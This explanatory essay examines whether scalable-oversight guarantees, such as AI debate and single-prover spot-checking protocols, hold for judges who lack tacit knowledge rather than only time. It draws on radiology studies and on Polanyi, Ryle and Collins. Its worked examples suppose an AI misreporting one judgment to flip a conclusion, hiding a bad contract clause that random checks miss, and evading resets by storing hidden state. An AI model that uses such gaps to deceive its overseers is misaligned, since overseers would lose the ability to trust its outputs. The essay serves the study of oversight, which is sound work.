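# Do Guarantees for Overseeing AI Cover Judges Who Lack Knowledge and Intuition, or Only Computation?

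## What scalable oversight is and how its guarantees are proved

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system when people lack the time or the ability to check all of its work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions with different emphases. Amodei and colleagues (2016) wanted to make effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described supervising systems that might outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

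*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scalable oversight as research on techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. For a few of these techniques, researchers have proved that, under stated assumptions, a weak judge who follows the technique's rules will reach the right verdict on a much stronger AI's claims.

### Why training needs a judge

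Developers train an AI by rewarding good outputs, so something has to decide which outputs are good. Sometimes this is easy. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of AI debate, gives the example of the board game Go, where a short program can determine the winner from the final position. When a language model learns to predict text, a simple formula compares its prediction with the word that came next. For vaguer qualities such as helpfulness, developers ask human raters which of two answers is better and train on their replies.

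That last method needs a rater who can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much they demand of this person. A person can simply demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform, but a person can still recognise success, as when a robot with an unfamiliar body does a backflip. On still harder tasks, the person cannot assess even the finished work, because it is too difficult to follow without help or contains a flaw too subtle to notice. Training on these tasks still rewards whatever the rater approves of, so an answer with a hidden flaw gets the same reward as a sound one.

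The flaw can be as small as a few phrases in a law. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for the New York State legislature. Key phrases in those laws gave him enormous personal power, and the legislators who sponsored and passed the laws did not know it. If a language model drafted a law, knowledgeable lawyers would have to check the whole text before anyone could trust it, and that work would yield a single training example. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, make the same point about a long commercial contract. In both examples the difficulty is mainly cost, because lawyers who could find the dangerous phrase do exist but their hours are expensive.

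### How a weak checker can rely on a strong prover

Theoretical computer scientists have studied a similar situation, called an interactive proof, since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier to get it to accept a claim. The verifier has no reason to trust the prover. In scalable oversight, the AI is the prover, and the verifier is the person or weaker model that decides whether the AI's answer is right. "Judge" is the more natural word for that role.

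In the simplest example, the prover sends only one message. Suppose that A, B and C can each be true or false, and that three conditions must hold: at least one of A and B is true; if A is true then C is true; and B and C are not both true. The prover claims that some combination of values satisfies all three, and sends this one: A true, B false, C true. The judge checks each condition in turn and finds that it holds.

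With three letters, the judge could have found this alone because there are only eight combinations, but 300 letters have more than 10<sup>90</sup>. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, every known method for this problem amounts to a brute-force search through a number of cases that grows at least exponentially. But checking a proposed combination only requires reading each condition once, so a combination that satisfies them all convinces a judge who could never have found it.

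An interactive proof must have two properties. *Completeness* means that when the claim is true, an honest prover can get the judge to accept it. *Soundness* means that when the claim is false, no prover, however clever or dishonest, can get the judge to accept it, except with some small probability. (In work on AI training, soundness sometimes means that a false claim earns no reward.) The example has both properties, because if a satisfying combination exists, the prover can send it, and if none exists, any combination the prover sends will break at least one condition. This guarantee doesn't depend on the prover's motives, but it does require the judge to read every condition correctly.

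Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources they take, and three of these classes come up repeatedly in the theory of oversight:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check that quickly, as with the satisfying assignment.
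- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a similarly modest amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Most theorists think NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this counterpart as long considered a "warmup" for the P versus NP question.

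A single message from the prover is enough for problems in NP. A longer conversation, in which the judge asks the prover unpredictable questions, is enough for everything in PSPACE. The second result, a theorem from the early 1990s, made interactive proofs look promising for AI safety because it showed that a judge with modest resources can check claims that would take astronomically long to work out.

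### Human judgment as an oracle

The classical results apply to claims with an exact mathematical definition, which a claim like "this contract is fair" lacks. To cover such claims, researchers use an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question in a single step and whose inner workings no party can examine or exploit. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a query to the oracle represents asking a human a particular question, and the computer program that makes the queries represents a plan in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues note that an oracle can also represent a large database such as the web.

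*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes down a plan: search the literature, throw out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, then run a specified statistical analysis. A computer can do the statistics, but whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of human judgment, so the plan calls the oracle each time that question arises. An AI could carry out the plan by predicting what a human expert would say at each call, but someone would have to check the predictions, and a large review contains a great many of them. Theorists aim to reach the verdict that unlimited human checking would have produced while asking a human only a few questions.

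*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that formal analyses of this kind treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. A real person, however, can make mistakes when checking a claim.

Some older theorems also fail when a computation uses an oracle. The theorem about PSPACE requires the prover and judge to be able to look inside the computation, so it fails in general once part of the computation is a black box. Chen and colleagues say this is why researchers turned to an arrangement with a second prover.

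### Debate

In debate, a training method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question. After each states its answer, they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge then decides which AI said more that was true and useful, and that AI wins. Since one AI's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

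Their first example is a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover many other things, such as beaches, prices and the season, but the judge only has to consider the line of argument the debaters chose. If both are strong players and each picks its best reply, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole comparison.

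A second example, from arithmetic, shows the narrowing more exactly. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2<sup>30</sup>, which is a little over a billion. She also states how many are in the lower half of that range and how many are in the upper half. The judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After thirty rounds they reach a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has then settled a claim about a billion numbers with thirty additions and one primality test. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false half to point to and would have lost.

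Irving and colleagues showed that this kind of contest, played perfectly, can settle any question in PSPACE. Chen and colleagues note that this result, unlike the single-prover theorem, still holds when an oracle is added. The same approach works for the caffeine review. One AI writes out every step, including its predictions of what a human expert would say. The other AI points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone, asking a human at most one question.

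All of this depends on two conditions. First, Bob has to be able to find the false half, which is part of what Irving and colleagues meant by their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regarded the truth of that claim in any given setting as an empirical matter. Second, the dispute has to end at a point the judge can decide, because *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* states the guarantee for work that can "be broken down into human-judgeable steps". The prime-counting debate clearly meets this second condition.

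*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol such as debate in production.

### A judge with unlimited time and no training

A radiologist may see a tumour in a mammogram without being able to say how. In *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) describe radiologists' expertise as largely perceptual, and add that no amount of factual knowledge can make up for missing an abnormality.

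Experiments with very short exposures give some idea of how such a skill works. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 breast specialists 200 mammograms for half a second each and asked them to rate each one from normal to abnormal. Given one image with cancer and one without, the median specialist would have rated the cancerous one higher about 81% of the time. For mammograms with no visible sign of cancer, from women who later developed it, the figure was about 55%, a small but statistically significant improvement on chance.

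People without the training do not seem to have access to it. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) tested 23 undergraduates after a short presentation on common signs of abnormality. The students did not perform significantly differently from chance, whether they had half a second or as long as they liked. This is limited evidence, because they were told to go by first impressions and spent only about four seconds per image. Still, Raat and colleagues report that the exact visual features behind the experts' impression are not yet known, so the experts could not have given the students a list of them.

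In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) found that radiologists could also locate abnormalities better than chance after a quarter of a second. So an expert can often point to the place, but may be unable to explain, in words that an outsider could check, why this grey patch is a tumour and a similar one is not.

Suppose an AI with this skill claims in a debate that the image shows a tumour, and its opponent denies it. The judge is intelligent and honest and has unlimited time, but has never studied a mammogram. The debaters narrow their dispute to one patch of tissue, as the rules intend, and ask the judge to rule. Unlike in the dispute about primes, the judge may be unable to answer this last question, however long they study the patch. *Debate update*, a report on early experiments with debate, describes the same problem from the honest debater's side. The debater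 may know that a claim is true for a reason that it cannot convey to the judge, "for example, an intuition based on seeing many examples".

The guarantees of scalable oversight might hold for any judge who follows the protocol, including this one, whatever the judge knows. Or they might hold only for a judge who could have reached the answer unaided with enough time, and who needs the AI only to save labour. Part of the dispute is whether unlimited time would let the untrained judge become a trained one, which would reduce a lack of knowledge and intuition to a lack of computation.

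Whether developers can find a qualified judge depends on how far the AI is ahead of human experts. They can appoint a radiologist to judge an AI that sees roughly what good radiologists see, but they have no one to appoint once it has learned to recognise something that no radiologist can. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company might use debate training to argue that an AI is safe to use for research inside the company, and it limits the argument to a slightly superhuman system. One of its key assumptions is that human answers reliably reward what is correct on the questions that the debate puts to people.

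Experiments help less when the gap is large, because researchers can score a judge only on questions whose right answers they already know. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, hopes to make up for this with what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet some specification if it gets enough resources, including good human data. In its 2025 research agenda, the institute warns that tasks people can oversee easily may be unusually well suited to alignment methods, and so may hide how those methods fail.

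## How the theorems represent the human judge

Each theorem represents the judge as a mathematical object, and whether the guarantee covers the untrained judge with the mammogram depends on what that object can do. In the main results, the object is limited only in its time or in how many questions it can ask a human.

### A judge who is a fast program

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, the time limit that defines P. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. With this judge and perfect play, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

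The proof uses logical formulas in which each variable comes with the words "there is" or "for every". One example is "there is an x such that, for every y, x equals y", where x and y can each be true or false. This formula is false, because whatever value x has, y can have the other. Two debaters can settle whether a formula is true by playing a game. Alice says it is true and picks a value for each "there is" variable. Bob says it is false and picks a value for each "for every" variable. They pick in the order the variables appear. In the example, Bob picks the opposite of whatever Alice picked, the judge sees that the two values differ, and Bob wins. If the formula ended with "x or y is true" instead, Alice could make x true and win whatever Bob picked.

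The game works the same way with 300 variables. A judge working alone might have to consider 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of values, but the debaters pick one combination and the judge tests only that one. Alice can always win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false, because of what "there is" and "for every" mean. A textbook theorem completes the proof by showing that every problem in PSPACE translates into a formula of this kind that is not much longer than the original problem.

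The number of turns in a debate determines which problems the judge can decide. With no turns, the judge answers alone and can only handle problems in P. With one turn, an AI offers a solution and the judge checks it, which gives NP. Further turns give successively larger classes, which theorists believe to be distinct, and if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE. Irving and colleagues matched P to tasks that a person can demonstrate, NP to tasks where a person can only recognise success, and the higher classes to games between AIs.

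This judge understands every symbol in the formula, never misreads one, and lacks only time. Irving and colleagues acknowledged at the end of their paper that the judges in their model are "limited but free of error" and that the complexity results are only analogies.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post that applies the same analysis to several other training methods, makes explicit the assumption that the human can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing beyond it. Real people don't fit this description. A commenter on the post pointed out that they could not multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P, but could solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten conditions, even though the general problem is among the hardest in NP. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as problems get larger, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time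 and attention.

That objection is still about how much computation a person can do. The model doesn't represent a judge who has plenty of time but doesn't know what a tumour looks like.

### Why researchers turned the human into a black box

Nobody knows how to write a program that decides whether a contract is fair, so later results replace the program with an oracle for human judgment, called H. With this oracle, the classical theorem that a single prover can convince a judge of anything in PSPACE no longer applies.

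The proof of that theorem turns logic into arithmetic. It writes true as 1 and false as 0, replaces "x and y" with xy, and replaces "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The arithmetic agrees with the logic for 0s and 1s, but it also works for other numbers. If x is 2 and y is 3, for example, "x or y" becomes −1. Such values have no logical meaning, but they are very useful for catching lies. The prover has to make claims about polynomials that summarise the formula, and two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points. If the prover misstates a polynomial, checking it at one random point from a large range will almost certainly expose the lie.

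H has no values at those other points. For example, a lawyer can say whether clause 14 of a contract is fair, and a computer can store that question as a string of 0s and 1s. If one of the digits becomes a 2, the string no longer encodes a question, and the lawyer has nothing to answer. So the judge cannot make the random check that the whole method relies on.

Complexity theorists say that a result *relativises* if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The single-prover theorem does not relativise, but the debate theorem does. If the formula in Alice and Bob's game ends with a question to H, they still pick values in turn, and the judge still tests a single combination. Once the values are chosen, the question is a specific one in ordinary words, which a human can answer, and nobody has to examine how H works.

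*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites a rule from UK AISI's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Relativising is not enough, however. An oracle that everyone shares can represent human intuition, including its limits, but it does not represent machine intuition, which is whatever an AI has learned to recognise and people have not.

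### One wrong line in ten thousand

The debaters in the 2018 theorem can compute for as long as they like, which no real AI can do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) limited the honest debater to a realistic amount of computation and also counted the questions a human has to answer. They called the result doubly efficient because the honest AI does little more work than it would need to solve the problem, and the judge does far less.

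Their simplest protocol is the debate over the caffeine review. Alice writes out all T steps of the plan, including her predictions of H's answers, and Bob names one step he considers wrong. The judge checks that step against the earlier results it depends on. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins otherwise.

Suppose the plan has 10,000 steps, made up of 6,000 calculations and 4,000 human judgments about particular studies. If an expert needs five minutes for each judgment, checking them all would take about eight weeks of full-time work. In the debate, the expert answers at most one question. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, where T is the number of steps, so here it is about 130,000 basic operations, up to a constant factor.

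Suppose Alice misreports the judgment on line 6,214 to reverse the review's conclusion, then calculates everything after it correctly. Each later line follows from the lines above it, so line 6,214 is the only one that would fail the judge's check. Bob, who has carried out the plan himself, names the first line where his results differ from hers. The judge asks the expert about that line alone, the expert's answer contradicts Alice's, and Bob wins. If Alice had been honest, Bob would have lost whichever line he named. Without Bob's help, a judge who checked 100 lines at random would have a 1% chance of finding the false one.

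Bob can do this only if he can predict H as well as Alice can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both AIs can, arguing that a language model already has a lot of information about how people judge things and learns more during training. They concede that this may overestimate the AIs' ability. The assumption also explains how the protocol saves human time. A debater that consults H is only making a prediction, so a person has to answer only when the judge consults H. Bob also has to be able to find the flaw. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, deals with arguments in which he cannot.

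People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper has a second version in which H answers with certain probabilities. Alice might say that a human would call a study clearly flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters and checks whether close to 3/4 of them call it clearly flawed. Tiny errors in these probabilities could add up over thousands of steps, so the theorem requires a limit, K, on how sensitive the plan is to them. If no probability is off by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer is off by at most K times that amount. The number of questions the judge has to ask is proportional to K², however long the plan is.

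In these theorems, a "constant" number of questions is one that does not grow with the length of the task, but it can still be very large. Under the published protocol's formula, a judge would need about 20 million samples even if K were 1. The version for a consistent H requires only one question.

A third version does not assume that the plan is already written. Alice proposes a plan, gives a step-by-step argument for it and then carries it out, and Bob may object to any step of the argument too. The guarantee holds for arguments that people could have verified by extremely extensive reflection. So the judge here lacks about eight weeks of time, and for each of the 4,000 questions there is an expert who could have answered it.

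### Counting what the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits of the input and transcript that a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict.

Their main method resembles the debate over 10,000 lines. Any computation of a fixed size can be written as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates with two inputs each. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate he disputes. The judge reads that number and three more bits, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this comes to about log<sub>2</sub> s + 3 bits, which is 17 bits for 10,000 gates and 43 for a trillion.

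The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log<sub>2</sub> n bits, and choosing at random what to read saves at most a few. The paper also shows that the problems for which some fixed multiple of log n bits is enough are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE in which the computer also gets advice that depends on the length of the input but not on its content. In the proof that few bits are enough for these problems, Alice writes out the judge's own computation as a circuit, so that Bob can dispute a single gate. The proof that few bits are enough for no other problems relies on the fact that such a judge can only ever look at a limited number of places. The debaters can skip the rounds that the judge would never read, and the judge's whole procedure fits in a table in the advice. So if an efficient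 debate can decide a problem, it can do so with a judge who reads almost none of the debate.

In the paper's example, an input of a million bits needs around 20 queries, regardless of how complex the problem is. But this figure is the lower bound, since log<sub>2</sub> of a million is about 20. The method above needs more queries as the circuit gets larger, though the number rises very slowly.

Each of these queries reads a single bit rather than asking a human expert a question. The circuits contain no H, and the judge already knows the function that the debaters are arguing about. The paper's judge therefore understands everything in the debate but has time to read only a small part of it. The paper lists queries about human values among its open problems, along with debaters whose computing power is limited.

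### Checking a single AI

Debate requires that one of the two AIs argues for the truth and is strong enough to catch the other. Chen and colleagues wanted to do without this assumption and rely on a single AI. But Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) had proved, in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, that for computations that query a random oracle, no general method lets a single prover convince a judge with a short check. This holds even if the judge can question the prover at length and the prover has limited computing power.

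Chen and colleagues explain the reason informally: if the conclusion depends on every one of the oracle's answers, a single false answer is enough to change it. Line 6,214 was such an answer. Without an opponent to point it out, the judge has to check every answer.

They therefore restricted their method to *robust* computations, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the caffeine review would reach the same conclusion with up to 40 of its 4,000 judgments wrong, so that ε is 1%. An AI that wants a false conclusion now has to falsify more than 40 judgments, and spot checks have a good chance of finding one:

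1. The AI writes out the full list of questions and answers and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, which prevents it from changing the list later.
2. The AI proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that the conclusion follows from the list.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, which here means 200, and puts those questions to H.

If more than 1% of the answers are false, the probability that the judge misses all of them is at most 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. With 400 questions, this bound drops below 2%.

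This version relies on the AI being unable to break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that holds against an AI with unlimited computing power, but it takes more of the judge's time. It also needs more human answers when later questions in the plan depend on the answers to earlier ones.

Guan and colleagues found a way to avoid the cryptography and most of the extra work. A judge who controls the computer that an AI runs on can save the AI's state, ask about one entry in the list, restore the saved state and ask about another. The AI cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it does not remember the first. This fails if the AI can store information where the reset does not erase it. The number of questions is still proportional to 1/ε.

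The method was tested on computations that consult the oracle up to 67 million times. The oracle was a small image classifier rather than a person. The judge made a median of about 76 queries, with the chance of accepting a false result set at about one in a trillion. So few random checks can only give that much certainty if a false result requires wrong answers to about 30% of the queries, so the test computations must have been very robust. For a computation that tolerates wrong answers to only 1% of its queries, the judge would need to make nearly 2,800 checks.

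Chen and colleagues say it is an open question how many real tasks are robust. They argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that changes with one answer isn't worth much. For tasks that are not robust, they suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority view. This would correct occasional mistakes, but not an error that everyone shares.

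The main example in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper, a long contract, seems to be a poor fit. One bad clause can make the whole contract unacceptable, so the verdict may depend on a single answer. They mention that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Asking five lawyers about each clause makes each answer more reliable, but an AI hiding one bad clause still has to lie about only that clause, and random checks will probably miss the lie.

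*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a method that needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. In its example, an AI uses an employee's confidential medical records to assess whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The oracle is a physician, who answers medical questions about the records and digitally signs each answer. The AI can then prove to the employer that the assessment follows from the physician's answers, without showing the employer the records. This saves the employer time, but the physician still has to answer the questions because nobody else can sign the answers.

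In this example, the employer can check the proof without knowing any medicine because the physician knows it. In that sense, the theorems cover a judge who lacks knowledge, provided that the judge can question someone who has it. Whoever H is, H must be able to supply that knowledge.

### What counts as the right answer

In the theorems that use H, the right answer is whatever the plan would return if H answered all of its questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in their 2023 paper that for laws and contracts "correctness is defined by human judgement". H therefore cannot be wrong about any of the plan's questions, because the model contains no separate fact to compare H's answer with. H cannot be ignorant either, since an oracle always returns an answer and that answer counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real human judgment is fallible, and leave an H that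 makes mistakes as an open problem.

The consequences depend on who H is. Suppose first that H is an experienced radiologist who recognises tumours but cannot say how. The guarantee is unaffected, because the theorems treat H as an oracle and use only its answers. The AIs have to predict the radiologist's answers and the judge has to ask for one of them, and neither task requires an explanation. The theorems therefore fully cover tacit knowledge on the judge's side. This is an advantage of treating the human as a black box, since a theory that required explicit criteria could not cover such a radiologist.

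Suppose H is the untrained judge and the plan is the single question "Does this patch show a tumour?" By definition, the right answer is whatever this judge would say after looking at the patch. If the judge would say no, the debater who argues for "no" counts as honest and wins, while the debater who has correctly recognised a tumour loses. The theorem's soundness and completeness guarantees still hold, but they ensure only that the debate will agree with the judge's guess.

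A better plan might ask only questions that the untrained judge can answer, such as whether one patch is brighter than another, but it would then need a rule for turning those answers into a diagnosis. Radiologists cannot write that rule down because no one knows the exact features behind their impressions.

The AI's own tacit knowledge can enter these models only when Alice proposes the plan or the solution herself. The theorem does not restrict how she finds it, so she may use an intuition that no human shares. She then has to defend the proposal with steps that H can assess, so she cannot offer the intuition itself as evidence. For example, "I have seen a million of these images, and this one looks malignant" is a poor step, because H can assess it directly only by looking at the image and seeing the same thing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* introduces a second oracle to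 represent what the AI has learned.

The researchers who proved these theorems acknowledge the limit. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that sophisticated arguments would depend on concepts the judge cannot understand, and that their theoretical result might not hold once AIs relied on powerful but informal reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observed in 2023 that a very capable AI might quickly carry out a computation with no transcript short enough for a human to check. In Chen and colleagues' model, the judge has a full description of the computation and "is just too weak to perform the computation by himself". They leave open whether any such protocol could work for a task that people do not know how to describe.

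## Four ways a judge can be weaker than the AI

A judge who lacks the time to count primes needs different help from a judge who has never studied a mammogram. The theorems describe the first judge well. Whether they cover other judges depends on what those judges lack and how they could get it.

Experimenters tend to divide judges' weaknesses in two. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, set some tasks in which the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, which they call information asymmetry. In their other tasks everyone had the same material, and the gap lay in skill and reasoning. But a judge with less skill may be slow, may never have met the relevant ideas, or may have an untrained eye, and these weaknesses have different remedies. It is more useful to separate four gaps:

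- A judge has a *computation gap* if they could reach the answer from what they already know, given enough time. More time would close it.
- A judge has an *information gap* if they lack facts or data that they would understand if someone showed them. A document would close it.
- A judge has a *concept gap* if they lack an idea that they need in order to understand the claim or the grounds for it. They could not follow the document, so someone would have to explain the new idea.
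- A judge has a *tacit gap* if they lack a perceptual or practical skill whose holder cannot put it fully into words. An explanation would not be enough, and the judge would need practice on many examples, with feedback on which answers were right.

Information, concept and tacit gaps are all *knowledge gaps*.

A case can be classified by trying the remedies in this order and stopping at the first that works. Two restrictions keep the tests distinct. First, "more time" means time to work with what the judge already has, which excludes seven years of medical training, though whether that distinction holds is disputed. Second, the document must contain the grounds for the claim, because a note saying "yes, it is a tumour" would close any gap, but only for a judge who trusts whoever wrote it.

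### What tacit knowledge is

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), gives many examples. Cyclists may have no idea, or an entirely wrong one, of how they keep their balance. A witness can recognise a face at a glance, but any description they gave would fit millions of other people. British police then had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, such as eyes, lips and chins, and even the result was only one clue among others. Polanyi put medical diagnosis in the same group, because a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside.

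Polanyi argued that teachers can pass these skills on even though they can't put what they know into words. A teacher can only point to instances, and the pupil has to work out what they have in common. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher couldn't say. A radiologist who shows a student fifty tumours is teaching in roughly this way.

Other people may be able to explain a skill that its holder cannot. In one experiment Polanyi describes, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people came to expect the shock after those syllables, but picked out the wrong ones when questioned. The psychologists had the full list. Polanyi noted that people can readily observe such signs once they know what they are. A tacit gap like this would become an information gap as soon as somebody worked out the list.

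Gilbert Ryle had described a different obstacle in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim there is. The opponent memorises them all but still plays stupidly, because they don't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle thought it was always possible, in principle, to state the reasons for a skilled person's success, but someone can be given those reasons and still be unable to use them. So even if radiologists did manage to write down the features of a tumour, an untrained judge might fail to recognise them in an image.

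Ryle's other example is closer to debate. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the first premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher could keep adding premises forever without success, because the pupil needs to make an inference and more statements do not supply it. Debaters can also offer only statements, so they would fail in the same way with a judge who could not see that the figures for the two halves determine the figure for the whole.

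Philosophers have since disputed whether knowing how is a separate kind of knowledge. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that it is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, a person who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for them to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the standard counterexample, in which a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner believes this, and it is true, but they might still drown. Defenders of the view often reply that the beginner has the right fact under the wrong "mode of presentation", and that a swimmer grasps the same fact in a practical way. Critics find the idea of a practical mode of presentation obscure, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it does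 not solve the problem.

Oversight faces much the same problem whichever side is right. On Ryle's view the untrained judge lacks a skill, while on Stanley and Williamson's the judge lacks a fact, though it may be one that nobody can pass on by stating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the difference between seeing a murder and hearing about it from a prosecutor. The eyewitness knows a fact, but merely telling someone about the murder does not give them the same knowledge. On either view, the judge can hear "this is what a tumour looks like", believe it, and have no idea what to make of the next image. Ryle wrote in a later book that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". Even those who reject his account of what a skill is can accept that as a description of how people acquire one.

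### Untold and untellable knowledge

Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has got round to telling it. The sociologist Harry Collins came to this subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. They had to spend time with people who had already built one, much as an apprentice would, but a lot of what they picked up could have gone into a manual. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, therefore divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

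- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe but have not. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise what the other person needs to know.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what the body can do without the person being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Science could explain it in principle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge comes from taking part in the life of a society. Nobody can make it explicit as far as we can foresee, although Collins allows that some genius might do it tomorrow.

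In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins adds that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to a person who lacks them. This makes it hard to know what an oversight protocol can do, since that depends on which kind the judge lacks.

Relational tacit knowledge should cause the least trouble, because it can be put into words. A judge who lacks it is missing information or concepts, and a debater who can win by explaining them has a reason to do so. Problems remain if neither debater realises what the judge is missing.

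Somatic tacit knowledge is a more serious problem. "Somatic" means bodily, which fits cycling better than radiology, but a radiologist's trained eye is similar in that an explanation of it may exist in principle and still be of no use to a judge today. A protocol that relies on statements can't give the judge this knowledge until somebody finds the explanation, and Ryle's chess player is a reason to doubt that finding it would always be enough.

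Human judges often have the advantage in collective tacit knowledge. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can do much of the work, but deciding how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes someone who knows what people in that society expect of bread. Deciding whether a contract clause is fair is arguably similar. The theorems handle a judge with this knowledge well, as they do when H is an experienced radiologist. The protocol would work poorly if the judge came from outside the society whose standards were in question.

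### When a claim breaks down into parts the judge can check

A skill that its holder cannot explain does not always put the judge at a disadvantage. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* discusses HCH, an imagined scheme in which a person delegates parts of a question to copies of themselves. The post recounts a puzzle put to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The task is to find that house's number and n. Ramanujan replied with a formula that solved the whole class of such problems, and said he had known what form the answer would take as soon as he heard the question.

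The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. A judge can check this without Ramanujan's insight by adding the numbers from 1 to 203 and the numbers from 205 to 288, which both total 20,706. *Intuition*, a post on breaking reasoning into small tasks, quotes the researcher Rohin Shah, who mentions Ramanujan as an intuition against the idea that all reasoning can be broken up this way. The example suggests that some people find answers in ways that do not break up into steps, but a judge has to check the answer, and here the check is easy to break up.

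Whether a claim can be broken down into parts that a judge can check therefore depends on both the claim and the judge. Suppose an AI supports its claim with a few simpler claims, supports each of those with simpler ones still, and continues until it reaches questions that the judge answers directly. The result is a tree that ends in these *leaf questions*. A claim is *decomposable for a judge* if it has a tree in which the judge can correctly answer every leaf question and assess every step from a group of claims to the claim they support. Ryle's pupil could answer the leaf questions but not assess the steps.

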